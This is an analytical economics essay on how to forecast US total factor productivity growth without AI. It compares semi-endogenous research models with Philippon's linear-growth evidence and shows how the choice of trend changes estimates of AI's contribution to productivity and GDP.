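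When education levels stop rising, growth in living standards slows more than TFP growth. Growth accounting counts a better-educated workforce as more labour input, so the end of rising education slows growth in output per hour without directly slowing TFP growth. It slows TFP growth indirectly if universities stop producing a growing supply of people who can do research.

The limit on research itself is much further off. In 1993 less than 1 percent of the American labour force did research by the official definition, and nothing physical prevents that share from doubling or tripling. To hold TFP growth at 1 percent on their path without AI, Korinek and colleagues assume that research and development rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with its share growing by 2.8 percent a year. At that pace research would take about 7 percent of GDP in 2050, which is conceivable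 but would be a large commitment, and more than a quarter in 2100, which is hard to imagine. The limit on the share is therefore a good reason to expect slower growth at some point, but a weak reason to expect it in the next 25 years.

One temporary source of growth has also replaced another in the past. In the nineteenth century, much of America's growth came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital, which the economic historian Paul David called a "grand traverse". When that ended, growth did not slow, because schooling and research took over as sources of growth. Someone applying Jones's reasoning to investment in 1900 would have wrongly predicted a slowdown. Jones raises this example himself and accepts that something similar could happen again.

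### What the numbers of researchers show

A more direct test of the forecast is whether research is already growing more slowly. Jones's 2022 paper uses OECD counts of full-time equivalent researchers, which run to 2018. The last column below applies the long-run formula, with β = 3.1, to the more recent growth rates.

| Researchers in | Earlier growth, percent a year | Growth 2003–2018, percent a year | TFP growth this supports, percent a year |
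|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 (1981–2003) | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| OECD countries | 4.1 (1981–2003) | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| OECD, China and Russia | 3.2 (1991–2003) | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The results in the last column are rough, because the estimate of β comes from US research spending, while the table counts researchers. Still, they show that much of the disagreement is about which countries to include. If only American researchers are counted, growth in their number slowed by 38 percent, and TFP growth should eventually settle around 0.7 percent. Including China and Russia nearly eliminates the slowdown in research growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the current growth of global research effort at less than 5 percent a year, which is compatible with either a large slowdown or almost none.

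American companies use ideas from everywhere, so the American count alone is too narrow. But much Chinese research may have gone into catching up with technologies that other countries already had, which doesn't raise American TFP. Jones sets the Chinese figures aside because he doesn't know how much weight to give them. The OECD count is probably a fair compromise up to 2018, but it will become a worse one as more Chinese research reaches the frontier.

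According to the model, the slowdown in American research after 2003 explains only a small part of the slump in TFP growth that began at about the same time. If the growth of research input fell from 3.4 to 2.1 percent, TFP growth would decline by about 0.1 percentage points in the first ten years. Measured TFP growth fell by a full percentage point between 1995–2004 and 2004–2023. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat that drop as the start of the decline that the model predicts.

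### A population that stops growing

The number of researchers depends on the size of the population. Korinek and colleagues cite official projections that the American labour force will grow about 0.4 percent a year. If the share of workers in research stopped rising, and only American research mattered, the formula would give long-run TFP growth of little more than 0.1 percent a year.

Populations may also shrink. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration. In 2015–2020 the fertility rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Deaths already exceeded births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain.

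With a constant number of researchers, TFP keeps rising without limit, though ever more slowly. With a shrinking number it approaches a ceiling. Jones gives a formula for the highest level technology can reach when the number of researchers falls at a rate η:

A_max = A₀ · (1 + βg₀ / λη)^(1/β)

where A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate of technology when the decline begins. If TFP is growing 1 percent a year and the number of researchers begins to fall by 1 percent a year, TFP can rise by another 58 percent or so and no further. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, calls a declining world population a distinct possibility, and warns that an economy can get trapped on this path if the right policies come too late. The approach to the ceiling would take many decades, however, and populations in the countries that do most research are not yet falling at anything like that rate.

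### Where new researchers could come from

The most practical objection to the forecast is that the world has so far used very little of its talent for research. It has more than 7 billion people but fewer than 10 million full-time equivalent researchers, or one or two per thousand people.

China and India are the largest source of potential researchers. Fernald and Jones note that China produced almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but 25 percent more than the United States in 2010. They expect the rise of China, India and other emerging economies to keep the number of researchers growing rapidly for several decades. Jones later estimated that if development triples the number of researchers in the world, income per person will eventually be 44 percent higher, and if it multiplies the number by seven, 91 percent higher. If half of the effect arrives within a century,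 annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher.

Women are another source of potential inventors. They made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Brouillette that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. People from poor families are also underrepresented among inventors. Bell and colleagues found that contact with inventors during childhood strongly affects who becomes one, and that girls, children of some races and children from low-income neighbourhoods have less of this contact, even when their maths scores are as good as other children's.

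These are level effects, since each pool of talent is finite, but a level effect that takes a century to arrive can be treated as growth in any practical forecast. Adding the upper estimates for new countries and for women to the 0.3 percent that population growth supports gives growth in income per person of about 1 percent a year, half the 2 percent rate since 1950. These gains make a fall to 0.3 percent within this century look too pessimistic, though both depend on policies and on development that may not happen.

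A constant number of researchers could sustain growth if each generation were a fixed percentage more capable than the last, but Jones doubts that education can achieve this. An extra year of schooling raises a person's productivity by perhaps 5 percent, but schooling cannot keep getting a year longer every generation. For capability to keep rising without longer schooling, a child whose parents have twice the skills would have to learn twice as much from each hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence for an effect that large. It would also imply that growth sped up over the twentieth century as schooling increased, which did not happen.

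### Could constant research sustain constant growth?

Fully endogenous growth models, such as Romer's, set β at zero, which leaves g = ν · R^λ. Productivity growth, g, then depends on the amount of research, R, so it does not fall when research keeps growing but at a slower rate.

The fall in research productivity is evidence against this, since TFP growth should otherwise have risen along with research input. Research may have spread over more products, but that would not explain why research productivity has also fallen for single products such as the computer chip.

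Constant growth from constant research also requires β to be exactly zero, or another force to cancel it exactly. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that once machines gradually take over research tasks, returns can exceed the knife-edge value, which makes growth speed up. But this claim is about automation, not constant human research.

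Whether β is exactly zero hardly matters for a forecast of a few decades. Suppose that TFP is growing 1 percent a year and research input stops growing. With β at 3.1, TFP growth halves in about 32 years. With β at 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, it takes 500 years, so a forecaster couldn't distinguish it from constant growth. The case for constant growth therefore requires only that β be small for the economy as a whole, but the aggregate data point to a value around 3. If the number of researchers shrinks, growth eventually fades even with β = 0, because technology then approaches a ceiling in Romer's model too.

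### How much depends on β

Estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The estimate for the whole economy depends on how much of the fall in TFP growth is attributed to research. If the slowdown in TFP growth had other causes, such as weaker competition, β would be closer to 2.5 than 3.1, and research growth of 2.1 percent would support TFP growth of about 0.8 percent instead of 0.7. Jones's 2002 estimates of the combined effect of λ and β are even less precise. They imply that 1 percent population growth adds between 0.05 and 0.33 percent a year to output per worker in the long run.

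This uncertainty affects the timing of the slowdown more than its eventual size. Suppose that TFP growth was close to λn/β in the past and will be again. Then the ratio of future to past TFP growth equals the ratio of future to past growth in research input, whatever λ and β are. If research input grows 38 percent more slowly, TFP eventually will too. A forecaster who estimates β from that history can therefore get the size of the eventual slowdown roughly right even if the estimate of β is badly off. With a low β, the slowdown arrives too late to matter for a forecast to 2050, while with a high β, most of it arrives by then.

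The calculation assumes that β will stay constant. Fernald and Jones stress that economists chose this form of the equation partly because it is convenient and roughly fits the past, and that nobody knows what the ideas still to be discovered are like. Discoveries might keep getting harder at the same rate, or become easier past some point. They might come in waves, one for each general-purpose technology, or run out. More precise data on the past wouldn't settle which will happen.

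## Does TFP grow along a line or an exponential curve?

A forecaster can also expect slower growth without any theory of research. If TFP rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, its percentage growth falls as its level rises. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argued that TFP has behaved this way in nearly every country with long records. He later developed the argument with two central bank economists in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026; this Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones). If they are right, simply extending the historical record already gives a slowing path without AI.

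### The two models

The exponential model, which economists have used since Solow's work in the 1950s, is

ln A(t+τ) = ln A(t) + gτ + noise

where A is TFP, g is its growth rate and τ is the number of years ahead. The linear model is

A(t+τ) = A(t) + bτ + noise

where b is a fixed amount per year. Suppose TFP starts at 100 and first rises by 2. In the exponential model, the annual gain is 4 by the time TFP reaches 200. In the linear model it is still 2, so growth has fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent. The models therefore disagree about whether the annual gain gets bigger as the level rises, and a researcher can test that.

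*Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) cites a study by Bourcarde and Herzmann that found linear GDP growth in 15 of 20 countries and exponential growth in the other five. Linear TFP is a weaker claim than linear GDP, because a more productive economy also builds more capital, so output per hour curves upward even if TFP rises along a line. Philippon estimates that output was rising by about $1,560 a year per full-time American worker around 2010. The linear model implies that this annual increase keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

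This helps reconcile linear TFP with the steady 2 percent trend in American GDP per person that Charles Jones describes. Philippon fitted an exponential curve and a quadratic one, whose annual gains rise steadily, to about 130 years of that series. The quadratic fitted slightly better, and the exponential curve missed the final value by about $8,000, or 13 percent. He gives this result little weight, because almost any upward-bending curve fits such data well after the fact.

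### Predicting 1984–2019 from 1947–1983

For that reason Philippon tests the models on years they haven't seen. He imagines two forecasters in 1983, George and Daniela, with American TFP data from 1947 onwards. George is certain that growth is exponential and fits a straight line to the logarithm of TFP, while Daniela is certain that it is linear and fits a straight line to TFP itself. Up to 1983 the two fits look equally good. When they are extended to 2019, George's forecast ends far above actual TFP and Daniela's stays close to it.

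Daniela's line sets TFP at 1 in 1947 and adds about 0.025 each year. That gain is 2.5 percent growth in 1947, 1.25 percent after 40 years, when TFP has doubled, and 1 percent after 60 years. On this view, the productivity slowdown comes from measuring TFP against the wrong benchmark, an exponential curve.

The line fits the long decline in TFP growth better than it fits the shorter swings. It implies TFP growth of about 1.3 percent a year in 1973–1995 and 1.1 percent in 1995–2004. The BLS figures for the business sector, which use a somewhat different measure, are 0.52 and 1.65 percent. Linear growth would account for slower growth in 2010 than in 1950, but not for the slump of 1973–1995 or the revival that followed.

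A forecast also depends on how TFP is measured. In Philippon's main data, compiled by the economists Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, every hour of work counts equally whatever the worker's education, so better schooling raises TFP. BLS instead counts better schooling as extra labour. Philippon checked whether this matters with a second American series, by the economist John Fernald, which he could calculate either way. The annual gain in TFP is steady at about 2.8 percent of the 1947 level when education is left in, but shrinks from roughly 2.6 percent at the start to 1.6 percent by 2019 when it is taken out, although this trend is not statistically significant.

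TFP as BLS defines it may therefore have been growing slightly slower than linearly. The broader measure stayed linear partly because American education levels were rising, and they have now stopped. Philippon acknowledges this risk. He adds that his estimate of the long-run gain may also be too high because it includes the one-time benefit of making better use of women's and Black Americans' talents since 1960.

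### How long it takes to tell the curves apart

Over short periods a line and an exponential curve are nearly identical. "Is Growth Additive?" includes a simple calculation of how long a researcher has to wait. Set TFP at 1 today and suppose that everyone knows it is growing at a rate g. After t years it will be e^(gt) if growth is exponential and 1 + gt if growth is linear. Suppose also that measured TFP differs from true TFP by a random error with standard deviation σ, and that a researcher wants the two forecasts to be n standard deviations apart before choosing. That requires

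e^(gt) − (1 + gt) ≥ nσ

When gt is small, the left side is close to (gt)²/2, so

t ≥ √(2nσ) / g

With growth of 2 percent a year and a measurement error of 1 percent, the line and the exponential curve take √0.04 / 0.02, or 10 years, to differ by two standard deviations. At 1 percent growth, close to the American rate today, they take 20 years. After ten years at 1 percent, they differ by only half a percent, which is less than the typical revision or business-cycle swing in TFP.

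Even 20 years is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that errors don't build up from year to year. In the models that Philippon and his co-authors estimate, a good or bad year shifts the level of TFP permanently, so the uncertainty grows with time. American TFP growth since World War II has varied by about 1.2 percentage points from year to year. If shocks of that size accumulate, telling the curves apart takes between 20 and 30 years at 2 percent growth, and more than 50 years at 1 percent.

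Despite its length, the record since 1973 therefore provides little evidence about whether TFP follows a line or an exponential curve. If both start at 1 percent growth in 1973, they are about 8 log points apart by 2019, which is about one standard deviation of the shocks accumulated over those 46 years. Most of the statistical power to distinguish the two models has to come from the decades of fast growth after World War II and the slowdown that ended them.

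### The Bayesian comparison

A test that fixes the trend in 1983 is also unfair to a sensible forecaster, who would revise the trend as new data came in. Callum Jones and colleagues therefore let it drift in both models. In their linear model,

A(t) = A(t−1) + b(t) + shock, with b(t) = b(t−1) + small shock

and in their exponential model,

A(t) = A(t−1) · (1 + g(t)) · e^shock, with g(t) = g(t−1) + small shock

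They compare the two on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946, in four steps:

1. They estimate how large the shocks in each model usually are.
2. For each year, they estimate the current trend from data up to that year only, then simulate the range of TFP levels each model implies ten years later.
3. They score each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the level that TFP actually reached, and add up the scores over time.
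4. They turn the linear model's lead, D, into a probability by Bayes' rule.

In the last step they deliberately favour the exponential model by giving it a prior probability of 0.9. They also discount the evidence, on the grounds that neither model is exactly true and that noisy data can easily produce a lead of 3, which an undiscounted calculation would treat as odds of 20 to 1. The weight on the linear model is

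w = 0.1 · e^(γD) / (0.1 · e^(γD) + 0.9)

with γ = 0.25. To reach 99 percent, the linear model needs a lead of about 27, compared with 7 if the evidence counted in full.

The weight on the linear model stays near 0.1 until about the 1970s, then climbs towards one and stays there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s, when growth had picked up. The exponential model fails mainly because it extends a run of good years into an ever-steeper path that TFP doesn't follow. The linear model also does better when we ignore the probabilities and compare only the size of the errors. Its mean squared error at ten years is less than half the exponential model's.

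Callum Jones and colleagues vary the analysis in several ways, and the weight on the linear model ends near one every time. They re-estimate the shocks each year with only the data available at the time, use horizons of 5 and 15 years, and let the trend return to an average instead of drifting freely. They also let the trend change abruptly at dates estimated from the data, in one case allowing the exponential model an extra change.

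In *Additive Growth*, an earlier version of the work, Philippon (2023) simulated 5,000 economies with truly exponential growth to see how often such a test would wrongly favor the linear model. Each simulation covered 73 years and used the average growth and volatility of the postwar United States. The linear model made smaller ten-year forecast errors in about a quarter of the simulations. But in the actual data its errors were smaller by about 1.5 percentage points, and a gap that large appeared in only 2 percent of the simulations. Among simulated economies that happened to grow more slowly in the second half, it appeared in 4 percent.

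However, those economies slowed only by chance. If something permanently lowered the American growth rate around 1973, exponential forecasts made in the 1960s would have been far too high even though growth was exponential both before and after. Philippon rejects testing against every possible slowdown, because a linear path is itself one of them. That is statistically reasonable, but the type of slowdown matters for forecasting, since a line implies that percentage growth will keep falling, while a one-time drop implies that it will continue at the new rate. The tests with abrupt changes in trend favour the line, but they depend on few events.

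The forecasts also overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Ten-year forecasts made in 1960 and 1961 share nine years, so a single bad decade counts against the exponential model many times. The discount in the formula offsets some of this. The posterior near one is best read as strong evidence against constant exponential growth since the 1930s, and much weaker evidence that the path is exactly straight.

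### Other countries

More countries could provide the independent evidence that one country's history lacks. Callum Jones and colleagues apply the same models to 23 countries from 1950 to 2022, most of them rich. The linear model's typical ten-year error is smaller in 22 of them, ranging from about a quarter of the exponential model's error in New Zealand to four fifths in Japan. (Greece is the exception in their table of errors, though their text names Ireland, where multinational companies distort GDP.)

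Most of these countries were catching up with the United States after the war, and growth that comes from copying better technology slows as the gap closes. An exponential forecast would fail there even if the technological frontier were moving exponentially. The linear model can also win without being right. Philippon's figures for the average annual gain, measured in every case against the American TFP level of 1947, show how much it has changed outside the United States:

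| Annual TFP gain, percent of the US level in 1947 | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the euro area and Japan, TFP has fallen well below its old line. A linear forecast made in 1990 would have been too high, and an exponential one higher still. Philippon considers this an advantage of the linear benchmark, because it separates countries with a real slowdown from those, such as Denmark and Sweden, that have kept pace with the United States. But a country's TFP can therefore follow a line for 40 years and then depart from it.

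Fast-growing Asian economies offer a better test, since the two models diverge sooner when growth is fast. Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, and TFP in both Taiwan and South Korea followed a nearly straight line over long periods. Exponential forecasts for Taiwan were much too high. The result for China is ambiguous. Chinese TFP stagnated until about 1980, then grew strongly, with growth speeding up between 2000 and 2010. Callum Jones and colleagues compare China around 1980 to the United States around 1930, when a change in the trend made the models hard to distinguish.

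### Professional forecasters

Professional forecasters have a reason to use whichever model predicts best, whereas academic economists may use the exponential model because it is convenient. Callum Jones and colleagues therefore checked which model better matches past forecasts. They took ten-year forecasts of output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made between 1992 and 2022, and projections by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, most of them since 1983. They converted these into TFP forecasts and calculated how probable each one would be under each model.

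The professional forecasts match the linear model with a probability close to one. The council's forecasts do too, until optimistic projections in its 2017–2021 reports lower the probability. Where the linear model's forecasts differed from the professionals', the model's were usually closer to what happened, especially between 2010 and 2020.

This doesn't show that forecasters think productivity grows linearly. The survey asks for an average annual growth rate over the next ten years, and since 1992 the council has also published a single percentage rate for each projection period. A constant percentage rate is an exponential path. The forecasts match the linear model because the rates are modest, and a modest exponential path looks like a line over ten years. A forecaster who assumed exponential growth but lowered the rate after each disappointment would produce much the same numbers. The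 finding suggests that forecasters have not expected growth to return to its postwar rate.

### The jump around 1930

Any line with a positive slope reaches zero if extended far enough back, so TFP can't have followed the same line forever. In the American data, with TFP in 1890 set to 1, the annual gain more than tripled, from 0.017 before 1933 to 0.057 afterwards. Philippon's statistical test dates the change to 1933, but he regards the date as uncertain, somewhere between the late 1920s and the Second World War. This timing fits the work of economic historians who place the large-scale adoption of electricity and the internal combustion engine in those years.

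The change also explains why nobody noticed the linear pattern earlier. Solow's 1957 paper used data for 1909–1949, with the jump in the middle. When Callum Jones and colleagues ran their test on those years alone, the initial probabilities barely moved, so an economist in 1957 had no good statistical reason to reject exponential growth.

To go back further, Philippon uses British GDP per person, since Britain was probably the technological leader before the United States. He raises it to the power of two thirds to remove the usual effect of capital, and assumes that hours worked per person and capital's share of income didn't change. He calls these assumptions "heroic". In the 2023 version, with TFP in 1930 set to 100, estimated TFP is flat until about 1650, then rises by about 0.1 points a year until 1830, 0.46 points a year until 1930, and 4.2 points a year after that. The last increase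 in slope is probably exaggerated, because the series also switches in 1930 from Britain to the United States and from the rough proxy to measured TFP.

These segments get steeper each time, so together they form a curve that bends upward much as an exponential does. Philippon accepts this and proposes a hybrid. In most years the annual gain stays the same, but with a small probability p a new general-purpose technology arrives and resets it to some fraction ξ of the current TFP level. The expected gain next year is then

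(1 − p) · b + p · ξ · A

where ξ takes its average value. With p at zero this is the linear model, and with p at one it is the exponential model. He estimates p at between 0.5 and 1 percent a year, which implies a 12 to 22 percent chance of at least one change of regime in any 25 years.

With only three changes in nearly four centuries, one of them inferred from poor data, that probability is little more than a guess. Still, someone who expects TFP to continue along its present line should allow some chance of a steeper one. A steeper slope would belong in the path without AI if fusion power or some new biotechnology caused it, but would count as AI's contribution if AI did. Philippon also leaves open whether a general-purpose technology raises the annual gain permanently or its effect wears off. If it wears off, the path without AI could fall below the line.

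### Trend or volatility?

A sharper criticism concerns the noise. *report likelihood ratios*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong a few weeks after Philippon's first version, complained that he hadn't reported how much more probable the data are under one model than the other. Its author calculated this for American TFP since 1954, with a constant trend in each model. The data were about 50 times more probable under the linear model, which would be strong evidence for it.

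Almost all of that advantage came from volatility. TFP growth became steadier over the period, a change economists call the Great Moderation. The linear model implies this, because shocks of a constant absolute size become smaller percentages as TFP rises. The standard exponential model assumes shocks of a constant percentage size, so it fits worse even if its trend is correct. Letting volatility change over time in both models reduced the ratio from 50 to about 1.56. Someone who began with even odds would then give the linear model a 61 percent chance.

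Philippon presented the steadier growth as a point in favour of the linear model, and in a sense it is, since one assumption explains two facts. But a TFP forecast depends on the trend. If volatility fell for some other reason, such as better monetary policy or a smaller role for manufacturing, the steadier growth is no evidence that the trend is linear.

The later versions largely deal with this objection, at least for forecasts ten years ahead. In 2023, Philippon gave the exponential model shocks of constant absolute size, like those in the linear model, and the probability of the linear model still went to one at every horizon except one year. The 2026 draft keeps percentage shocks, but the linear model also does better in a test that allows their size to change three times. The comparison of average forecast errors doesn't depend on a model of volatility in the same way.

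The exception at one year matters because the essay's calculation also looks one year ahead. A line and a curve that start from the same point are almost identical after a year, so one-year changes mostly reflect noise and provide little evidence about the trend. The ratio of 1.56 therefore means that this method can't settle the matter on postwar data, not that the two trends are equally good. Ten-year forecasts provide more information about the shape, although there are only a few separate decades to test them on.

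The essay's other calculation uses the long British record. Philippon's line with three changes of slope has 11 adjustable numbers, including the volatility of each period, so it is bound to fit better than an exponential with two. Given the same number of adjustments, the exponential fitted better by a factor of 3,742. The author warns that such a large ratio more likely reflects a mistake or a failed search for the best fit, and the search did start from Philippon's dates. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that growth was linear within each historical era, which is a separate claim from linear growth since the 1930s.

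### What "conditionally additive" means

Even in the modern period, TFP could follow a path between a straight line and a constant-percentage curve. Callum Jones and colleagues concede this, calling the linear model a useful approximation and claiming to reject only the "strong convexity" of the exponential one. Their tests could not rule out a path that bends upward more gently than an exponential.

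The claim has also become narrower. The abstract of the February 2026 draft reports strong evidence of additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the version the National Bureau of Economic Research published in July, Jones and colleagues report strong evidence that US TFP growth is "conditionally additive", and describe the international series and the professional forecasts only as consistent with the linear model. "Conditionally" seems to mean that, given the current trend, next year's expected gain doesn't depend on the level of TFP. On this reading, the trend itself can still change, as it did around 1930.

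The narrower claim fits the evidence better. It also challenges the common assumption that TFP growth will return to its postwar average, because that average includes the 1950s and 1960s, when the same absolute gain was a much larger percentage of TFP. It is less useful for judging whether growth will decline slowly from today's rate or not decline.

### How research could produce a line

The statistical tests use no data on research, so they can't show why TFP would follow a line or what would keep it there. The idea production function gives some possibilities. Multiplying its growth rate by the level of TFP gives the absolute gain per year:

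dA/dt = ν · R^λ · A^(1−β)

If β is 1, the last term disappears and the gain depends only on research input. Constant research then makes TFP grow along a straight line, because one idea doesn't change how much the next adds to TFP. If β is 0, as in Romer's model, constant research makes TFP grow exponentially.

Philippon argues that exponential growth of Romer's kind is implausible. Suppose the United States had adopted electricity 20 years earlier. If growth is exponential, the head start is a permanent percentage gain, and he estimates that TFP today would be 58 percent higher and output per hour twice as high. If growth is linear, TFP would be 10 percent higher. The smaller figure does seem more believable, but the argument counts only against β = 0. Growth can still be exponential in a semi-endogenous model, where the benefit of a head start fades.

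Callum Jones and colleagues conclude that the exponent on A is close to zero, which means a β of about 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.1, and the two estimates differ because the two groups treat research input differently. Measured research input has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If β and λ were both 1, the annual gain in TFP should also have risen 23-fold, but it hardly changed. Callum Jones and colleagues reply that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovation, and they accept that their finding doesn't explain why research productivity has fallen. A β of 1 is therefore hard to defend unless most of the measured increase in research was ineffective or illusory.

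TFP can also grow along a line if β is higher and research input grows just enough to offset it. That requires R^λ to rise in proportion to A^(β−1). With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, research input has to grow about sevenfold while TFP rises from 1 to 2.5, as TFP did in the 60 years after 1947. That is an average of 3.2 percent a year, roughly how fast the number of American researchers grew in the late twentieth century. On this account the straight line is a coincidence, because research could have grown faster and TFP would then have curved upward.

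Philippon mentions another way to get linear growth, from work by Charles Jones. Suppose each idea is a random draw and only the best one so far gets used. If the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, each doubling of the total number of draws raises the best one by the same amount. Exponential growth in the number of draws then produces linear growth in TFP.

These explanations fit the same historical line but imply different paths for TFP if research stops growing. TFP stays on the line if β is 1 but falls below it if β is 3.1, with the annual gain about a third smaller by the time TFP has risen another 20 percent. In the random-draw model, the annual gain would halve in 25 years if the number of draws had been growing 4 percent a year until then. A forecaster who extends the line without asking which explanation is right assumes either that research hardly matters or that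 it will grow fast enough to keep TFP on the line.

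## How the choice of trend changes the path without AI

The error from choosing the wrong trend depends mostly on how far ahead the forecast runs. In the example below, TFP starts at 1 and initially grows 1 percent a year, AI contributes nothing, and only later growth varies. Growth compounds continuously, so a constant 1 percent raises TFP by exactly 10 log points in 10 years and 25 log points in 25 years.

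### Four paths from the same start

If TFP is exponential, A(t) = e^(0.01t), and growth stays at 1 percent.

If TFP starts at 1 and grows linearly by 0.01 every year, then A(t) = 1 + 0.01t. The growth rate is the annual gain divided by the level, or 0.01 / (1 + 0.01t), which is 0.91 percent after 10 years and 0.80 percent after 25.

The idea production function, g = ν · R^λ · A^(−β), takes a few more steps. At the start A is 1, so ν · R^λ must equal the starting growth rate, g₀. If research input then grows at a rate n,

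g = g₀ · e^(λnt) · A^(−β)

Since dA/dt = gA, multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = g₀ · e^(λnt)

The left side is the rate of change of A^β / β. Adding up both sides from year 0 to year t gives

A(t)^β = 1 + β · g₀ · (e^(λnt) − 1) / (λn)

With β = 3.1, λ = 1, and both research and TFP initially growing 1 percent a year, this simplifies to A^3.1 = 1 + 3.1 · (e^(0.01t) − 1). After 25 years the right side is 1.880, so TFP is 1.880^(1/3.1) = 1.226 times its initial level, and its growth rate is 0.01 × 1.284 / 1.880, or 0.68 percent a year.

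If research input stays constant, the last fraction in the general formula becomes t, which leaves

A(t) = (1 + β · g₀ · t)^(1/β) and g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

With β = 1, productivity again follows a straight line. With β = 3.1, growth after 25 years is 0.01 / 1.775, or 0.56 percent.

| Path without AI | Growth after 10 years, % | TFP after 10 years | Shortfall, log points | Growth after 25 years, % | TFP after 25 years | Shortfall, log points |
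|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.105 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.284 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.91 | 1.100 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.250 | 2.7 |
| Research grows 1% a year | 0.83 | 1.095 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.226 | 4.6 |
| Constant research | 0.76 | 1.091 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 1.203 | 6.5 |

For the line after 25 years, the shortfall is 25 − 100 · ln 1.25, or 2.7.

### How pessimistic the research paths are

Both research paths start with research growth already well below its recent pace. The number of researchers grew 2.1 percent a year in the United States and 2.8 percent in the OECD between 2003 and 2018.

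The assumptions can also be judged by the research spending they imply. On the no-AI path of Korinek and colleagues, researchers' wages rise with output per worker, so the growth rate of research input equals that of the labour force plus that of research's share of GDP. If the share stayed at 3.5 percent and the labour force grew 0.33 percent a year, research input would also grow 0.33 percent a year, and TFP would be 5.9 log points short after 25 years. For research input to grow 1 percent a year, the share would have to reach about 4.1 percent by then. The slower paths could therefore occur without any cut in research, if the United States stopped raising the share of its income spent on it and foreign research didn't make up the difference.

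If research input keeps growing 2.1 percent a year, the path is much closer to linear TFP. After 25 years, TFP growth is 0.84 percent and the shortfall is 2.3 log points, compared with 0.80 percent and 2.7 log points for linear TFP. The two paths are close because, with β at 3.1, research input has to grow 2.1 times as fast as TFP to keep TFP on a straight line, and TFP growth starts at 1 percent a year. Forecasters who extend the line would therefore get nearly the same result for 2050 as those who extend the recent growth in the number of American researchers, even if they disagreed about why growth was slowing.

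### Ten years and twenty-five

Over five years, the choice of trend makes little difference. The shortfalls are between 0.1 and 0.4 log points, less than the 0.7 percent that AI adds to TFP by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' most cautious scenario.

Over ten years, the choice of trend matters about as much as the smaller published estimates of AI's effect. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, projects that AI will raise American TFP by 0.71 percent over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. That would more than offset the shortfall on the linear path, but it would offset only about four fifths of the shortfall if research grows 1 percent a year and just over half if research is constant. A forecaster who accepts Acemoglu's estimate must still choose a trend to say whether TFP will grow faster or slower than it does today. Anton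 Korinek's scenarios reach 18 percent annual GDP growth, according to AI Frontiers, and the choice of trend is irrelevant for someone who expects growth that fast.

The shortfalls are five to six times as large after 25 years as after ten. Over short periods, the linear shortfall is close to (g₀t)²/2 and the constant-research shortfall is close to β times that, so both grow roughly with the square of time. An AI effect that arrives over one decade and then stops raises the level of productivity but not its later growth, so it offsets a smaller share of the shortfall as time passes. After 25 years, the same 0.71 percent gain would offset about a quarter of the linear shortfall and about a ninth of the constant-research shortfall.

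The trends diverge widely over a century. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a scenario in which a hundred years of technological progress, at "roughly the same rate" as in the past century, is compressed into ten. The paper uses "technology" in a broad sense, but "roughly the same rate" is ambiguous when applied to TFP. Over a hundred years, TFP grows by a factor of 2.7 on the exponential path, 2.0 on the linear path, 1.8 if research grows 1 percent a year and 1.6 if research is constant. Compressing this growth into a decade would require TFP to grow 10 percent a year on the exponential path but only 4.6 percent with constant research.

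### The same growth, different contributions from AI

Suppose that measured TFP grows 0.9 percent a year over the next 25 years, or 22.5 log points in total, and that only AI pushes it off the path it would otherwise have taken. An economist who assumes that TFP would have grown exponentially without AI would conclude that AI lowered productivity by 2.5 log points, while one who assumes linear growth would conclude that AI raised it by 0.2. The estimated gain would be 2.1 log points if research would have grown 1 percent a year without AI, and 4.0 if it would have stayed constant.

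If TFP grew faster, at 1.2 percent a year, the economists would agree that AI had raised it, but their estimates of AI's contribution would still differ by 6.5 log points. The contribution would be 5.0 log points measured against the exponential path and 11.5 against the constant-research path.

### From TFP to GDP

A TFP shortfall usually leads to a larger GDP shortfall once capital adjusts. Callum Jones and colleagues give the standard calculation. Write output as

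Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

and suppose that firms keep adding capital until an extra unit earns just enough to cover its cost. If that cost doesn't change, capital stays in proportion to output. In logs, a gap of x in TFP then causes a gap y in output that satisfies

y = x + 0.4y, so y = x / 0.6

The x term is the direct loss, and the 0.4y term is the loss from having less capital. Each log point of missing TFP eventually lowers GDP by 1.67 log points. Every path in the table also includes labour force growth of 0.33 percent a year.

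| Path without AI | GDP shortfall after 10 years, log points | GDP shortfall after 25 years, log points | GDP growth after 25 years, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Linear | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Research grows 1% a year | 1.5 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Constant research | 2.1 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

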